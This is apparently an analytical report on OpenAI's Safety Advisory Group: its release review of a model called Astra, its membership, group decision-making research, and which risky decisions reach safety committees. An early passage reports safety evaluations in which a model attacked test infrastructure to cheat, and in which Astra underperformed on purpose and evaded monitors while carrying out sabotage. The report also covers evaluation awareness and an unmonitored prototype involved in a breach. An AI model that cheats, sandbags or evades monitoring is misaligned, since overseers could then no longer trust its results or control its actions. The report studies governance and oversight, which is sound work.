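For Astra, OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and unauthorised attacks by the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would initially get the most advanced cybersecurity features. This restriction depends on OpenAI choosing trustworthy users, so the SAG would need evidence about the selection process as well as the model.

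To see whether Astra would act without authorisation, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test behind the Hugging Face incident, with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the trials, while Astra never tried. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

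When reviewing these results, the SAG would need to know that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem called evaluation awareness. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of this problem and added that a lack of observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. When testers told Astra to evade this monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, so the reviewers had to weigh evidence of better behavior against evidence that misbehavior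 would be harder to detect.

### Judging the remaining risk

The SAG considers the Safeguards Report alongside the model's capabilities and the threat models, and can consult experts. It also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. For example, if a rival has already released a similarly dangerous model, OpenAI's release may add less risk than it otherwise would.

The group then has three options.

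1. **Recommend deployment.** The SAG is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
2. **Ask for more evidence.** The SAG wants further tests of how well the safeguards work before it decides.
3. **Find the safeguards insufficient.** The SAG recommends more or better safeguards, or different conditions for the release. For example, it might suggest a release to fewer users.

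Even the third finding comes with a suggested route to release. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This makes recommendations easier for leadership to accept, but it may discourage the group from concluding that no available safeguard is good enough.

The biggest gap in the procedure is that OpenAI does not define how confident the SAG must be, for instance by setting a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that without a stated level of assurance, the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment", though it considered the new structure more sensible than the old one. OpenAI does require staff to set a target for each safeguard, such as a minimum rate of refusals. But even if a model met every target, the SAG would still have to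 decide whether the combined protection was enough.

The SAG sends all its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, who made the final decision on Astra and can also act without the group. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards by the same standard as the SAG's first option, but did not estimate how much risk remained.

### The fast track

A full review may be too slow if OpenAI suddenly discovers that a model is more dangerous than it thought. The company can then ask the SAG to process a report urgently. The group's chair, who makes any final decisions required of the SAG, should also work with leadership on an immediate response.

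OpenAI describes the fast track in two sentences. It sets no deadline and does not say which parts of the normal review the group can skip. It presents the fast track as a response to a sudden risk, not as a way to speed up an ordinary launch.

### Recommendations, records and disclosures

The SAG's recommendations are its most important product, but its work also produces records that other people can use.

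| Output | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Recommendation on a release, with the SAG's reasons and any relevant risks | OpenAI's leadership |
| Record of the reports made to the SAG, its decision and its reasoning | Kept inside the company |
| Summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation | Employees who ask, with limits on highly sensitive information |
| Scope of the tests, their results, and OpenAI's reasons for deploying the model | The public, for major releases |
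| Information about safeguards | The public, if the model is beyond a High threshold |

OpenAI can shorten or redact what it publishes, for example to protect trade secrets or safety. More importantly, it promises to publish its own reasons for a release, but not the SAG's recommendation. If leadership rejected that recommendation, the public might never know, though an employee could find out by asking for a summary.

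The SAG also makes recommendations that are not about a particular release. It can advise leadership on investments that future models will require, such as research into a safeguard that does not yet exist. It also reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gives the group its research findings on dangers that the company cannot yet measure well, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, and the SAG considers whether the findings justify changing the company's practices.

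For Astra, OpenAI published the system card and a shorter summary, *Safety overview* (2026). Later in September, it added appendices to the card for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones, so the SAG's review of a related product could be much shorter than its review of the original model. That saves time, but it relies on someone noticing when the new product creates a risk that the earlier report did not cover.

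### How the SAG's role has changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set out the basic arrangement in December 2023, with the company's Preparedness team doing the research, the SAG giving advice and leadership making the decisions. Much of the 2025 description of the SAG repeats the beta word for word, but the evidence the group receives has changed much more.

Under the beta, the Preparedness team maintained a Scorecard showing whether a model's risk was low, medium, high or critical in each of several areas. The team reported monthly to the SAG, leadership and the board. The SAG assessed any proposed change to the ratings, and its chair sent the case to leadership with suggested next steps. In one of OpenAI's hypothetical examples, the team reported that a newly trained model posed a high risk because of its persuasive ability. Once the SAG's chair accepted the evidence, OpenAI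 had to protect the model against theft and could not release it until safeguards had reduced the rating to medium.

OpenAI measured this reduction by running the same tests on a version of the model without safeguards and on one with them. A model could go on sale only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower. In 2025, the company called this approach "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately. It did not explain the flaw in detail, but one likely problem is that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score low on a test of dangerous knowledge, even though a user who gets around the refusals can still obtain that knowledge.

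Under the new method, the SAG has better evidence but a less definite rule. It must now decide whether a set of safeguards is sufficient, whereas under the beta it could check whether the second rating was medium. OpenAI described the Capabilities Report as a new name for the Scorecard, and the Safeguards Report as a way to add detail about how it would design and check protections. The SAG already considered protections before this change. Shortly before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the group as evaluating "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies".

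The 2025 version also changed several of the group's other duties. The SAG gained responsibility for overseeing how well OpenAI designed, carried out and complied with the framework, in partnership with the head of the safety organisation. But it lost its role in two checks on the system:

- **Audits.** The beta promised that qualified outsiders would audit the test results and safeguards, on a schedule set by the SAG or at the request of leadership or the board. The 2025 version promises outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable evaluators are available. The SAG may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence.
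- **Safety drills.** Under the beta, the SAG was to call for a drill at least once a year, so that staff could practise their response to an emergency. OpenAI gave drills a lower priority in 2025 and chose to rely on continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. Those attempts can expose a technical weakness, but they do not show whether executives would make a good decision under pressure.

In the beta, OpenAI promised to make reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions where necessary. In 2025 it replaced this promise with a right for employees to request a summary. It also revised its description of the SAG's role, removing a statement that pausing deployment or development might be necessary as a last resort.

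### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on Californian and European rules, gave the SAG a role in legal compliance. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it must write down why and describe foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer be acceptable. Recommendations from the SAG and outside experts inform this written justification "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether this qualification applies to the SAG or only to the experts. If it applies to both, OpenAI could write the justification without a recommendation from the SAG.

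The new document covers a wider range of harms than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's for severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed the similar category of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The SAG's advice may therefore now apply to dangers that its main procedure doesn't cover.

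The SAG has less influence over the rules in this document. It can propose changes, as can executives such as the general counsel and the chief information security officer. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Monthly reports and the Scorecard | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Tests, risk tiers and expert advice |
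| The SAG's task | Assesses each case and suggests next steps | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, assesses safeguards and makes a recommendation on deployment | Makes recommendations that inform the written case for accepting a risk |
| The SAG's role in changing the rules | Reviews proposed changes | Reviews proposed changes | Can propose changes |
| Outside checks | The SAG can set the schedule for audits | The SAG can ask for expert opinions | Experts may assist the SAG |

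The Frontier Governance Framework left the SAG's procedure for reviewing a release in place. For more detail on how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework. The most serious level of cyber risk is the same in both documents, so a single finding about Astra could apply under both.

### Who decided that Astra might be Critical?

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. The Preparedness Framework makes the SAG responsible for such findings, but OpenAI did not mention the group in that announcement or when it confirmed the rating on 1 September. In the system card, OpenAI gives the rating with the words "we determined".

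The SAG may have made the August finding, perhaps using the fast track, which would fit the speed of the decision. Leadership may instead have acted without the group, or the safety staff may have reached a preliminary conclusion that the SAG considered later. The last explanation is plausible because OpenAI called its evaluations "preliminary" and was still testing the model. Public evidence confirms the SAG's role only in the later recommendation about releasing Astra.

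In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI had not yet specified them when it published the framework, but it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra during its August pause. It continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had put on hold. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" is not the same as a finding that the model is Critical, and that its new requirements were the standard the framework called for anyway. But in its May document, the company said it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that approach, the duty to halt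 would have begun with the August finding, and whether OpenAI complied would depend on whether its new requirements were adequate and in place before the work continued.

A published standard for Critical models would have made this easier to judge. OpenAI described many of its measures, including isolated test environments, encryption and constant monitoring. But without a standard set in advance, the people assessing Astra's safeguards had to work out what a Critical model required while the company was preparing to release one.

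### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company wanted to update a document written mostly in 2023, as models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. It also said it would introduce safeguards earlier in development and strengthen its monitoring.

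The Hugging Face incident exposed a problem with the timing of reviews. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The 2025 framework has a similar weakness. OpenAI can apply it to an unfinished model only if the company's forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk during development. If staff underestimate a model, the SAG may not receive a report on it until the company is preparing for its release.

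OpenAI has already made its monitoring less dependent on such forecasts. Constantin reported that automatic monitors must now check all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they add about 20% to the computing power required. This monitoring could catch a dangerous model that nobody had expected, but the rule does not give the SAG a new role, and Axios did not report any planned change to the group's duties.

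OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December 2026. Its 1 September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI used that version's thresholds to judge the model. It therefore released its first Critical model under rules it had already decided to replace. The planned extension to training could bring the SAG into decisions much earlier, but the company will need to specify what evidence the group receives about an unfinished model and whether training can continue while the group considers it.

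## Who sits on these committees and who appoints them

OpenAI has published rules for appointing members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) but has not listed them. Google DeepMind has named the leaders of its two councils without publishing how it chooses leaders or members. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any of the three bodies includes people from every department whose knowledge it needs.

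### The SAG's appointment rules

OpenAI set out four rules in an appendix to the 2025 Preparedness Framework:

- The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair.
- Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them.
- OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate, with leadership choosing each new chair.
- The chair makes any final decisions the group needs to make.

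OpenAI intends reappointment to preserve "continuity of knowledge and experience" and new members to bring fresh views. Continuity matters because reviewing a release can take months. For example, a member whose only term ended in mid-August 2026 would have left after OpenAI first warned about Astra but before it released the model.

The rules set few eligibility requirements. OpenAI calls the group cross-functional but does not say how many members it has, which departments must be represented, what members need to know, or when leadership can remove someone before their term ends. A group of two researchers and a product manager would satisfy the rules. Members may find it harder to object because the person they advise also chooses them.

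### The known members

OpenAI appears to have named only one SAG member, Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. In April 2025, a spokesperson told a news site that Agarwal chaired the group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Agarwal had led it for two months by then. The spokesperson described the chair as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards were necessary, so safety governance was probably Agarwal's main job.

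A one-year term that began in February 2025 would have ended in February 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it reappointed Agarwal or chose someone else, so the public does not know who chaired the SAG when it reviewed Astra.

Later documents add little about the SAG's membership. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework listed the SAG separately from the head of preparedness and several other executives, though any of them could also be a member. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, addressed the SAG alongside the board's safety committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. People who had recently worked at OpenAI therefore still regarded the SAG as an active body, but they did not name its members.

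OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding the names. Members see sensitive information about weapons and cyberattacks, and publicity could expose them to pressure or threats. But the company could still publish the number of members, their departments and their areas of expertise.

Google DeepMind has disclosed slightly more. It has named the leaders of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI Safety Council (ASC), and has described the professions represented on the RSC's apparent predecessor.

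| | SAG | RSC | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | The chief executive or a designee | Not published | Not published |
| How long do they serve? | One year, renewable | Members rotate, but the length of a term is not published | Not published |
| Has the company named a leader? | Yes, in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Has it named ordinary members? | No | No | No |
| Has it listed the departments or professions represented? | No | Only for the apparent predecessor | No |

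### Choices in designing a board

The 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues on AI ethics boards is a useful guide to what these companies could have done differently. It divides the design of a board into five choices:

1. what the board is responsible for;
2. its legal structure, including whether it is inside or outside the company;
3. who its members are;
4. how it makes decisions, and whether they are binding;
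5. what resources it has.

Who should sit on a board depends partly on its responsibilities. Schuett and colleagues consider six possible responsibilities, including overseeing releases, interpreting ethical principles and protecting whistleblowers. They warn that a board that reviews a company's risk management needs expertise that most ethics board members lack, and more time than a part-time board may have. The SAG has this kind of responsibility, since it oversees how well OpenAI follows the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has not said how much time members spend on the work.

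The paper gives reasons for and against each of the main options for membership.

| Option | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | They can get information more easily and understand how the company works. | Management can disband the group, and members have less protection if they support unwelcome measures. |
| Outsiders | They are more independent, and their appointment is a more credible commitment. | They take longer to get information, and few companies will accept the loss of control. |
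| A large board | It can handle more cases in more detail and include more kinds of people. | Qualified people are scarce, and agreement is harder to reach. |
| A small board | Discussion is easier and members know each other better. | One member's conflict of interest has more effect. |
| Senior members | They tend to know more about their subject, and executives may take them more seriously. | They are harder to recruit, and junior staff often do the actual work. |
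| Full-time members | They can study complex cases closely. | They are expensive and hard to find. |

Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They also favour members of different genders, races and nationalities, partly because a varied group is more likely to identify a risk nobody has seen before. Famous members can bring publicity, but a controversial appointment can put off other candidates and damage the board's credibility.

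The boards in the paper had 7 to 22 members. Meta's Oversight Board had 22, Microsoft's internal committee had 20, and Google's short-lived outside council had 8. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends more members for boards with more cases. This is limited guidance for a company like OpenAI because Microsoft's was the only internal committee in the comparison.

A company can draw on both employees and outsiders. A board of employees can invite an outside expert to explain the results of an audit, or send its own members to meetings of a research project. Microsoft's committee regularly invited engineers to join its working groups. The SAG can also consult independent experts, who give opinions without becoming members.

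Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee will often be the best way to choose a board's first members, because a bad initial choice can destroy the board. They add that the board would be more independent if it chose later members itself. They would allow a member to be removed only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for their opinion on a case. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice, for a maximum of nine years. OpenAI's leadership controls every appointment to the SAG, and members serve only one year at a time.

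The paper's recommendations rest on reasoning and a few cases. Its argument that a varied board will notice more risks is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

### The argument for mixed membership

Both companies present a mix of departments as a strength of their committees. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Some serious risks depend on facts from several departments.
2. Each department knows relevant facts that the others do not.
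3. When people from those departments meet, they pool what they know.

If all three are true, a mixed committee can find risks that every department would miss on its own.

Astra's release supports the first premise. Judging the plan to limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to vetted users required knowing what the model could do, how well the company checked its users, and whether the monitors would catch misuse by users who had passed.

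There is also some evidence that knowledge at OpenAI is scattered. A former employee told Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to find out what the company had promised or who was working on it. In August 2026, TNW argued that because OpenAI had divided its risk work by subject, no single team had a complete view of the risks. TNW acknowledged that risk specialists who work beside the engineers may learn more about the models. OpenAI's head of safety, who oversees all the subjects, could also bring the findings together.

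The more information is scattered in this way, the more a company needs a committee that can combine it, but psychologists have found that groups are often bad at this.

### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that writes software and asks a committee of three people to review it. All three have read in the same report that the agent passed its safety tests and that an automatic monitor will watch it. Each member also knows something that is not in the report.

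- **The researcher** knows that the agent sometimes ignores its instructions after about three hours of continuous work. This seems tolerable, because the monitor should stop it.
- **The security engineer** knows that, to save money, the monitor watches only the first two hours of each session. This seems tolerable too, because most sessions last a few minutes.
- **The product manager** knows that the largest customer plans to leave the agent running overnight. That looks like a sign of a successful product.

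Together, these facts mean the agent is likely to misbehave when nobody is watching. But no member has a reason to raise an alarm, and all three arrive at the meeting in favour of release. If they spend the meeting discussing the report, they will probably approve the agent.

### The hidden-profile experiments

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. Members can identify the best choice only if they share facts that each of them alone knows, because the facts they all know point to a worse choice.

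Stasser and Titus (1985) reported the first such experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the strongest, with eight good, four neutral and four bad qualities. Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad qualities.

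In some groups, every student read all of this information. In the others, each student read about all four of A's bad qualities but only two of the eight good ones. Between them, the four students still had all the information about A. Stasser and Titus divided the information about B and C in two ways. In one version, every student's information favoured B. In the other, two students had information favouring B and two had information favouring C.

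| Information given to the students | Students who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 83% |
| Divided, with everyone's information favouring B | 25% | 24% |
| Divided, with half favouring B and half favouring C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion helped the students who had all read the same information, but not those who had different information, even though they had the most to gain from talking. Groups split between B and C chose A least often, although Stasser and Titus had reason to expect that they would argue more and so bring out more facts.

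One explanation is probability. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to only one member then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four members has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. In a group of eight, the chance rises to 94% for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact only one person knows. Adding members can therefore make discussion more repetitive. First impressions make the problem worse, because someone who already prefers B has little reason to mention a good quality of A.

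Stasser, Taylor and Hanna later measured the imbalance directly in *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions of Three- and Six-Person Groups* (1989). Groups discussed 46% of the facts that all members knew, but 18% of the facts that only one member knew. The difference was greater in groups of six than in groups of three.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies, covering 3,189 groups, and found the same pattern. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned more of the shared facts than the unshared ones, by two standard deviations, which is a very large difference for psychology. It made no difference whether members met in person or communicated by computer.

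### What helps groups share information

Lu and colleagues found that groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. The share of the discussion spent on those facts mattered less. A chair should therefore make sure that each of these facts comes out at least once, even if the group spends most of its time on other things.

Several methods seem to help:

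- **Tell members who knows what.** Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, gave students clues about a murder mystery. Groups discussed more of the unshared clues when the experimenters announced at the start which member knew most about each suspect.
- **Include people who disagree.** Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied 135 groups of three in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong answer almost never found the right one. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when every member was wrong, and did best when one member already had the right answer. This conflicts with the 1985 result, so disagreement is a promising remedy but not a reliable one.
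- **Structure the discussion.** Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) combined 72 studies in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, and found that teams shared more information when their discussions were structured and cooperative. The 1989 experiment suggests a limit, since structure led its groups of six mainly to discuss more of what everyone already knew.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared less information when their members differed more from each other. This complicates the argument for mixed membership, because a committee drawn from several departments has more information to share than a committee of researchers, but its members may be less likely to share it.

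In the invented example, the chair could ask each member to name something the others probably don't know, but it might be better to ask what each member assumes about another department's work. The researcher would then say that they assume the monitor is still running after three hours, and the security engineer could correct the mistake.

### Laboratory groups and company committees

Most hidden-profile experiments used students who did not know each other, had no stake in the result and met once. The experimenters deliberately divided the facts so that the ones everyone shared were misleading. Nobody knows how often the facts in a real safety review are divided this way. A committee that discusses only its shared evidence can still choose well if that evidence points to the right decision.

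Professionals show the same habit. In *Diagnosing Groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave hypothetical cases to medical teams of a resident, an intern and a student. The teams discussed more of the information that all three had seen, and they raised it earlier. The residents, who led the teams, repeated the unshared facts more and more as the discussion went on, so a good leader may correct part of the problem.

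The SAG has several advantages over a group of students. Its members presumably know each other's jobs, and they can ask for more evidence and return to a question later. Most importantly, OpenAI's staff compile their findings in written reports before the SAG decides, so every member can read facts that only one person might otherwise know. But the reports leave out facts that their writers didn't know or thought unimportant, like the three in the invented example.

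In other ways, a company committee has a harder task. The experimenters knew the correct answer to the students' problem, while a safety committee may never learn whether a model it approved was safe enough. Its members may also have reasons to keep quiet, such as a product deadline or loyalty to their department. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", not for raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, if employees become less willing to report problems, the SAG's members will have less information to share.

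These experiments do not show that mixed committees are a bad idea. A committee of researchers alone could not have found the problem in the invented example. But putting people in the same room doesn't ensure that they will combine their knowledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published almost nothing about how their committees run discussions, such as whether each department reports separately or whether members record their views before hearing the chair's.

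## Which decisions reach a committee

A safety committee can influence only the decisions it sees. Coverage is the share of a company's risky decisions that the rules send to a committee and that reach it. A case has to reach the committee before the company acts, because a later review can only help prevent future mistakes.

Suppose a company makes 100 risky decisions in a year, and its rules require a review of 80 of them. Staff recognise that 60 of those 80 need a review, and they submit 54. The committee's coverage is 54%, however well it judges the cases it receives. The other 46 decisions escape review for different reasons:

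- **Gaps in the rules (20 decisions).** No rule requires a review, so staff can follow every procedure without the committee hearing about the decision.
- **Misclassification (20 decisions).** The rules require a review, but someone wrongly concludes that a model is too weak, or a change too small, to need one.
- **Skipped review (6 decisions).** Staff know that a review is necessary and go ahead without it.

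A company can close a gap in its rules by rewriting them, but this does little about misclassification, which requires better tests and forecasts, or skipped reviews, which require enforcement.

The percentage can also mislead, because a committee that reviews 99 minor updates and misses one dangerous training run has 99% coverage. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual percentage for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because neither company appears to publish the number of cases its committees review, and because nobody can count risky decisions that went unrecognised.

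### What OpenAI's rules send to the SAG

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has the most detailed published rules on what a committee should see. They apply to any new or updated deployment that meets two conditions. It must have a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, and no existing Safeguards Report may already address the corresponding risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

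- **Planned releases.** The rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally.
- **Major advances in agents.** They apply to any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff will use.
- **Changed conditions of use.** OpenAI might let customers fine-tune an existing model, publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or add an important feature. It needs a new review if the change means that the old reports no longer reasonably apply.
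- **Unexpected gains.** The rules apply to a small update, or to a distilled model, if its abilities increase much more than expected. A distilled model is one that learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model.

A model needs only a plausible chance of reaching a threshold to meet the first condition. The second condition saves the SAG from repeating work when existing safeguards suit a similar model.

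But the High level covers a wide range. In biology, it starts with a model that can help a novice create a known threat and ends just short of one that can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, so a new model could be much more capable than the last without reaching another threshold. OpenAI's first example suggests that the SAG would review such a model anyway, because it refers to "every" frontier model, but someone who relied on the general rule could argue that the existing report was enough.

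The rule on unexpected gains has a different problem, because staff can discover such gains only by testing the model. OpenAI says that distilled, fine-tuned or quantised versions of a model it has rated below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their abilities have increased significantly. (Quantised models store their numbers less precisely so that they are cheaper to run.) This is sensible for most copies, but if a team makes a cheaper copy, trains it further on security software and tests only its speed, nobody may have a reason to suspect that it has become better at cyberattacks.

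When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the SAG makes the final decision, so a product team cannot settle a doubtful case in its own favour. But the SAG can decide only if someone raises the doubt, and staff who feel sure that a model is harmless have no reason to raise it.

The framework can also cover an unfinished model if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk. The company then applies the rules to a suitable checkpoint (a saved version of the model), but it sets no fixed amount of training or computing power that triggers this.

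### Applying the rules to cases

The rules work best for an ordinary product launch and become less certain further from one.

| Decision | Does the framework require a review? | What might keep the decision from the SAG? |
|---|---|---|
| Release a new frontier model to the public | Yes | Staff skip the review |
| Give employees a far more capable coding agent | Yes, even if customers will never use it | Staff think the advance is not substantial |
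| Publish the weights of an existing model | Yes, if the old reports no longer apply | Staff assume that the earlier approval is enough |
| Release a distilled copy of a model rated below High | Usually not | Nobody tests the copy for new abilities |
| Improve an internal agent slightly every month | Unclear | No single update looks important |
| Test a research prototype that will stay inside the company | Unclear | Staff don't count the test as a deployment |
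| Start a large training run | Only if forecasts suggest a severe risk | The forecasts are wrong |

Publishing a model's weights shows why the conditions of use matter. While OpenAI runs a model on its own computers, it can monitor users and block them. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model without that monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publication may not change the model's abilities, but it would make a Safeguards Report that relied on monitoring useless.

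The agent that improves every month is a harder case. Suppose each version completes 5% more tasks than the one before. After a year, the agent completes about 80% more, since 1.05¹² is roughly 1.8. No single update is a substantial advance, and the gains are not unexpected because everyone can see the trend. The SAG should still receive the case under the general rule if the agent might reach a new threshold, but this depends on staff comparing each version with the threshold and not just with last month's version.

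A dispute about the limits of the rules arose in spring 2025, when security researchers raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. According to CyberScoop, a reply to those concerns cited the framework's general rule and a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritise safety testing on models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.1 outside the framework.

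A model's overall capability is a poor guide to some risks. A model can be weaker than its rivals on most tasks but better at one dangerous task, or so cheap that attackers can run thousands of copies. This does not mean that GPT-4.1 was dangerous or that OpenAI broke its rules. If OpenAI applied the framework correctly, any risk the researchers had found was one the rules did not cover.

Some gaps are deliberate. For example, the framework covers only severe harms. A committee that had to review every software update would have little time to review the dangerous ones.

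Google DeepMind has not published a comparable list of triggers for its Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). In 2023, the council relied on a separate team to identify which proposed models raised ethical or safety risks. If that team missed a risk, the project could have failed to reach the RSC, just as a wrong forecast can keep a model from reaching the SAG.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

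Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so a new model can reach the public through either company. The two created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models on both routes. In its response for the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Models that reached certain capability thresholds needed a review before their first release or "downstream deployment", such as their use in a Microsoft product.

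In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, before the model's release, without the board's clearance. Microsoft reportedly didn't tell the users about the test, which OpenAI had reportedly advised against. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised the investigation, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

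If this account is correct, the test is a clear example of a skipped review. The board existed to review models before their first use in products, and OpenAI's advice suggests that people had already discussed whether the test was wise. Microsoft may have considered a limited test different from a release, though there was little difference for the people who used it.

The report is compatible with Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, because the board could have done so after the test in India but before the model's general release in 2023. A list of the models a committee has reviewed therefore can't show whether every review happened in time. Outsiders would also need the date of each approval and the date the first users got access.

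Microsoft confirmed in a 2023 document that the board existed and that the companies used its process for GPT-4. The evidence that the Indian test lacked approval comes from journalists, not from a published record of the board's decisions. Windows Central summarised a further allegation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell the company's directors about the test, and reported that OpenAI's lead counsel had rejected the allegations. That denial may have concerned Altman's conduct rather than whether Microsoft ran the test.

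Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but that when Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof, she found it had approved only one. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner accused Altman of giving directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. Her accusation is consistent with Hagey's account but does not independently establish which additions the safety board had approved.

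The two cases call for different remedies. A company could prevent an unauthorised test by having its system block engineers from connecting a model to real users until it contains a record of the committee's approval. This is harder when two companies are involved, because each may control its own copy of the model. To prevent confusion about features, the record would have to list exactly what the committee approved, because "GPT-4" is too broad a description if some of its features are still waiting for a decision.

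OpenAI's 2025 framework offers weaker protection. Any employee can report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take corrective action if it finds one. Employees can also ask for a summary of the SAG's recommendations. These rights could expose a skipped review, but only if an employee knows that the committee should have seen the case and is willing to complain.

### The Hugging Face breach

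Constantin reported that the most capable model in the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, was an unreleased prototype that the company had underestimated and left unmonitored. OpenAI (2026) said the prototype was only for internal research and that the company had never intended to release it.

There is no public evidence that any committee had reviewed the test. In its statement on the incident, OpenAI mentioned the SAG only as a group that would review the findings after the investigation. OpenAI was also briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the new controls. The SAG may have considered the prototype earlier without OpenAI saying so, but the framework did not clearly require the SAG to consider it.

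OpenAI had no plans to release the prototype, so the rule on planned releases did not apply. The rule on agents might have applied, since it includes agents that are "deployed only internally", but OpenAI could reasonably say that it was testing the prototype and had not deployed it. That left the rule on unfinished models, which applies only when the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk. The breach therefore involved both a gap in the framework, which made a review depend on OpenAI's forecast, and a misclassification, because the company had underestimated the model.

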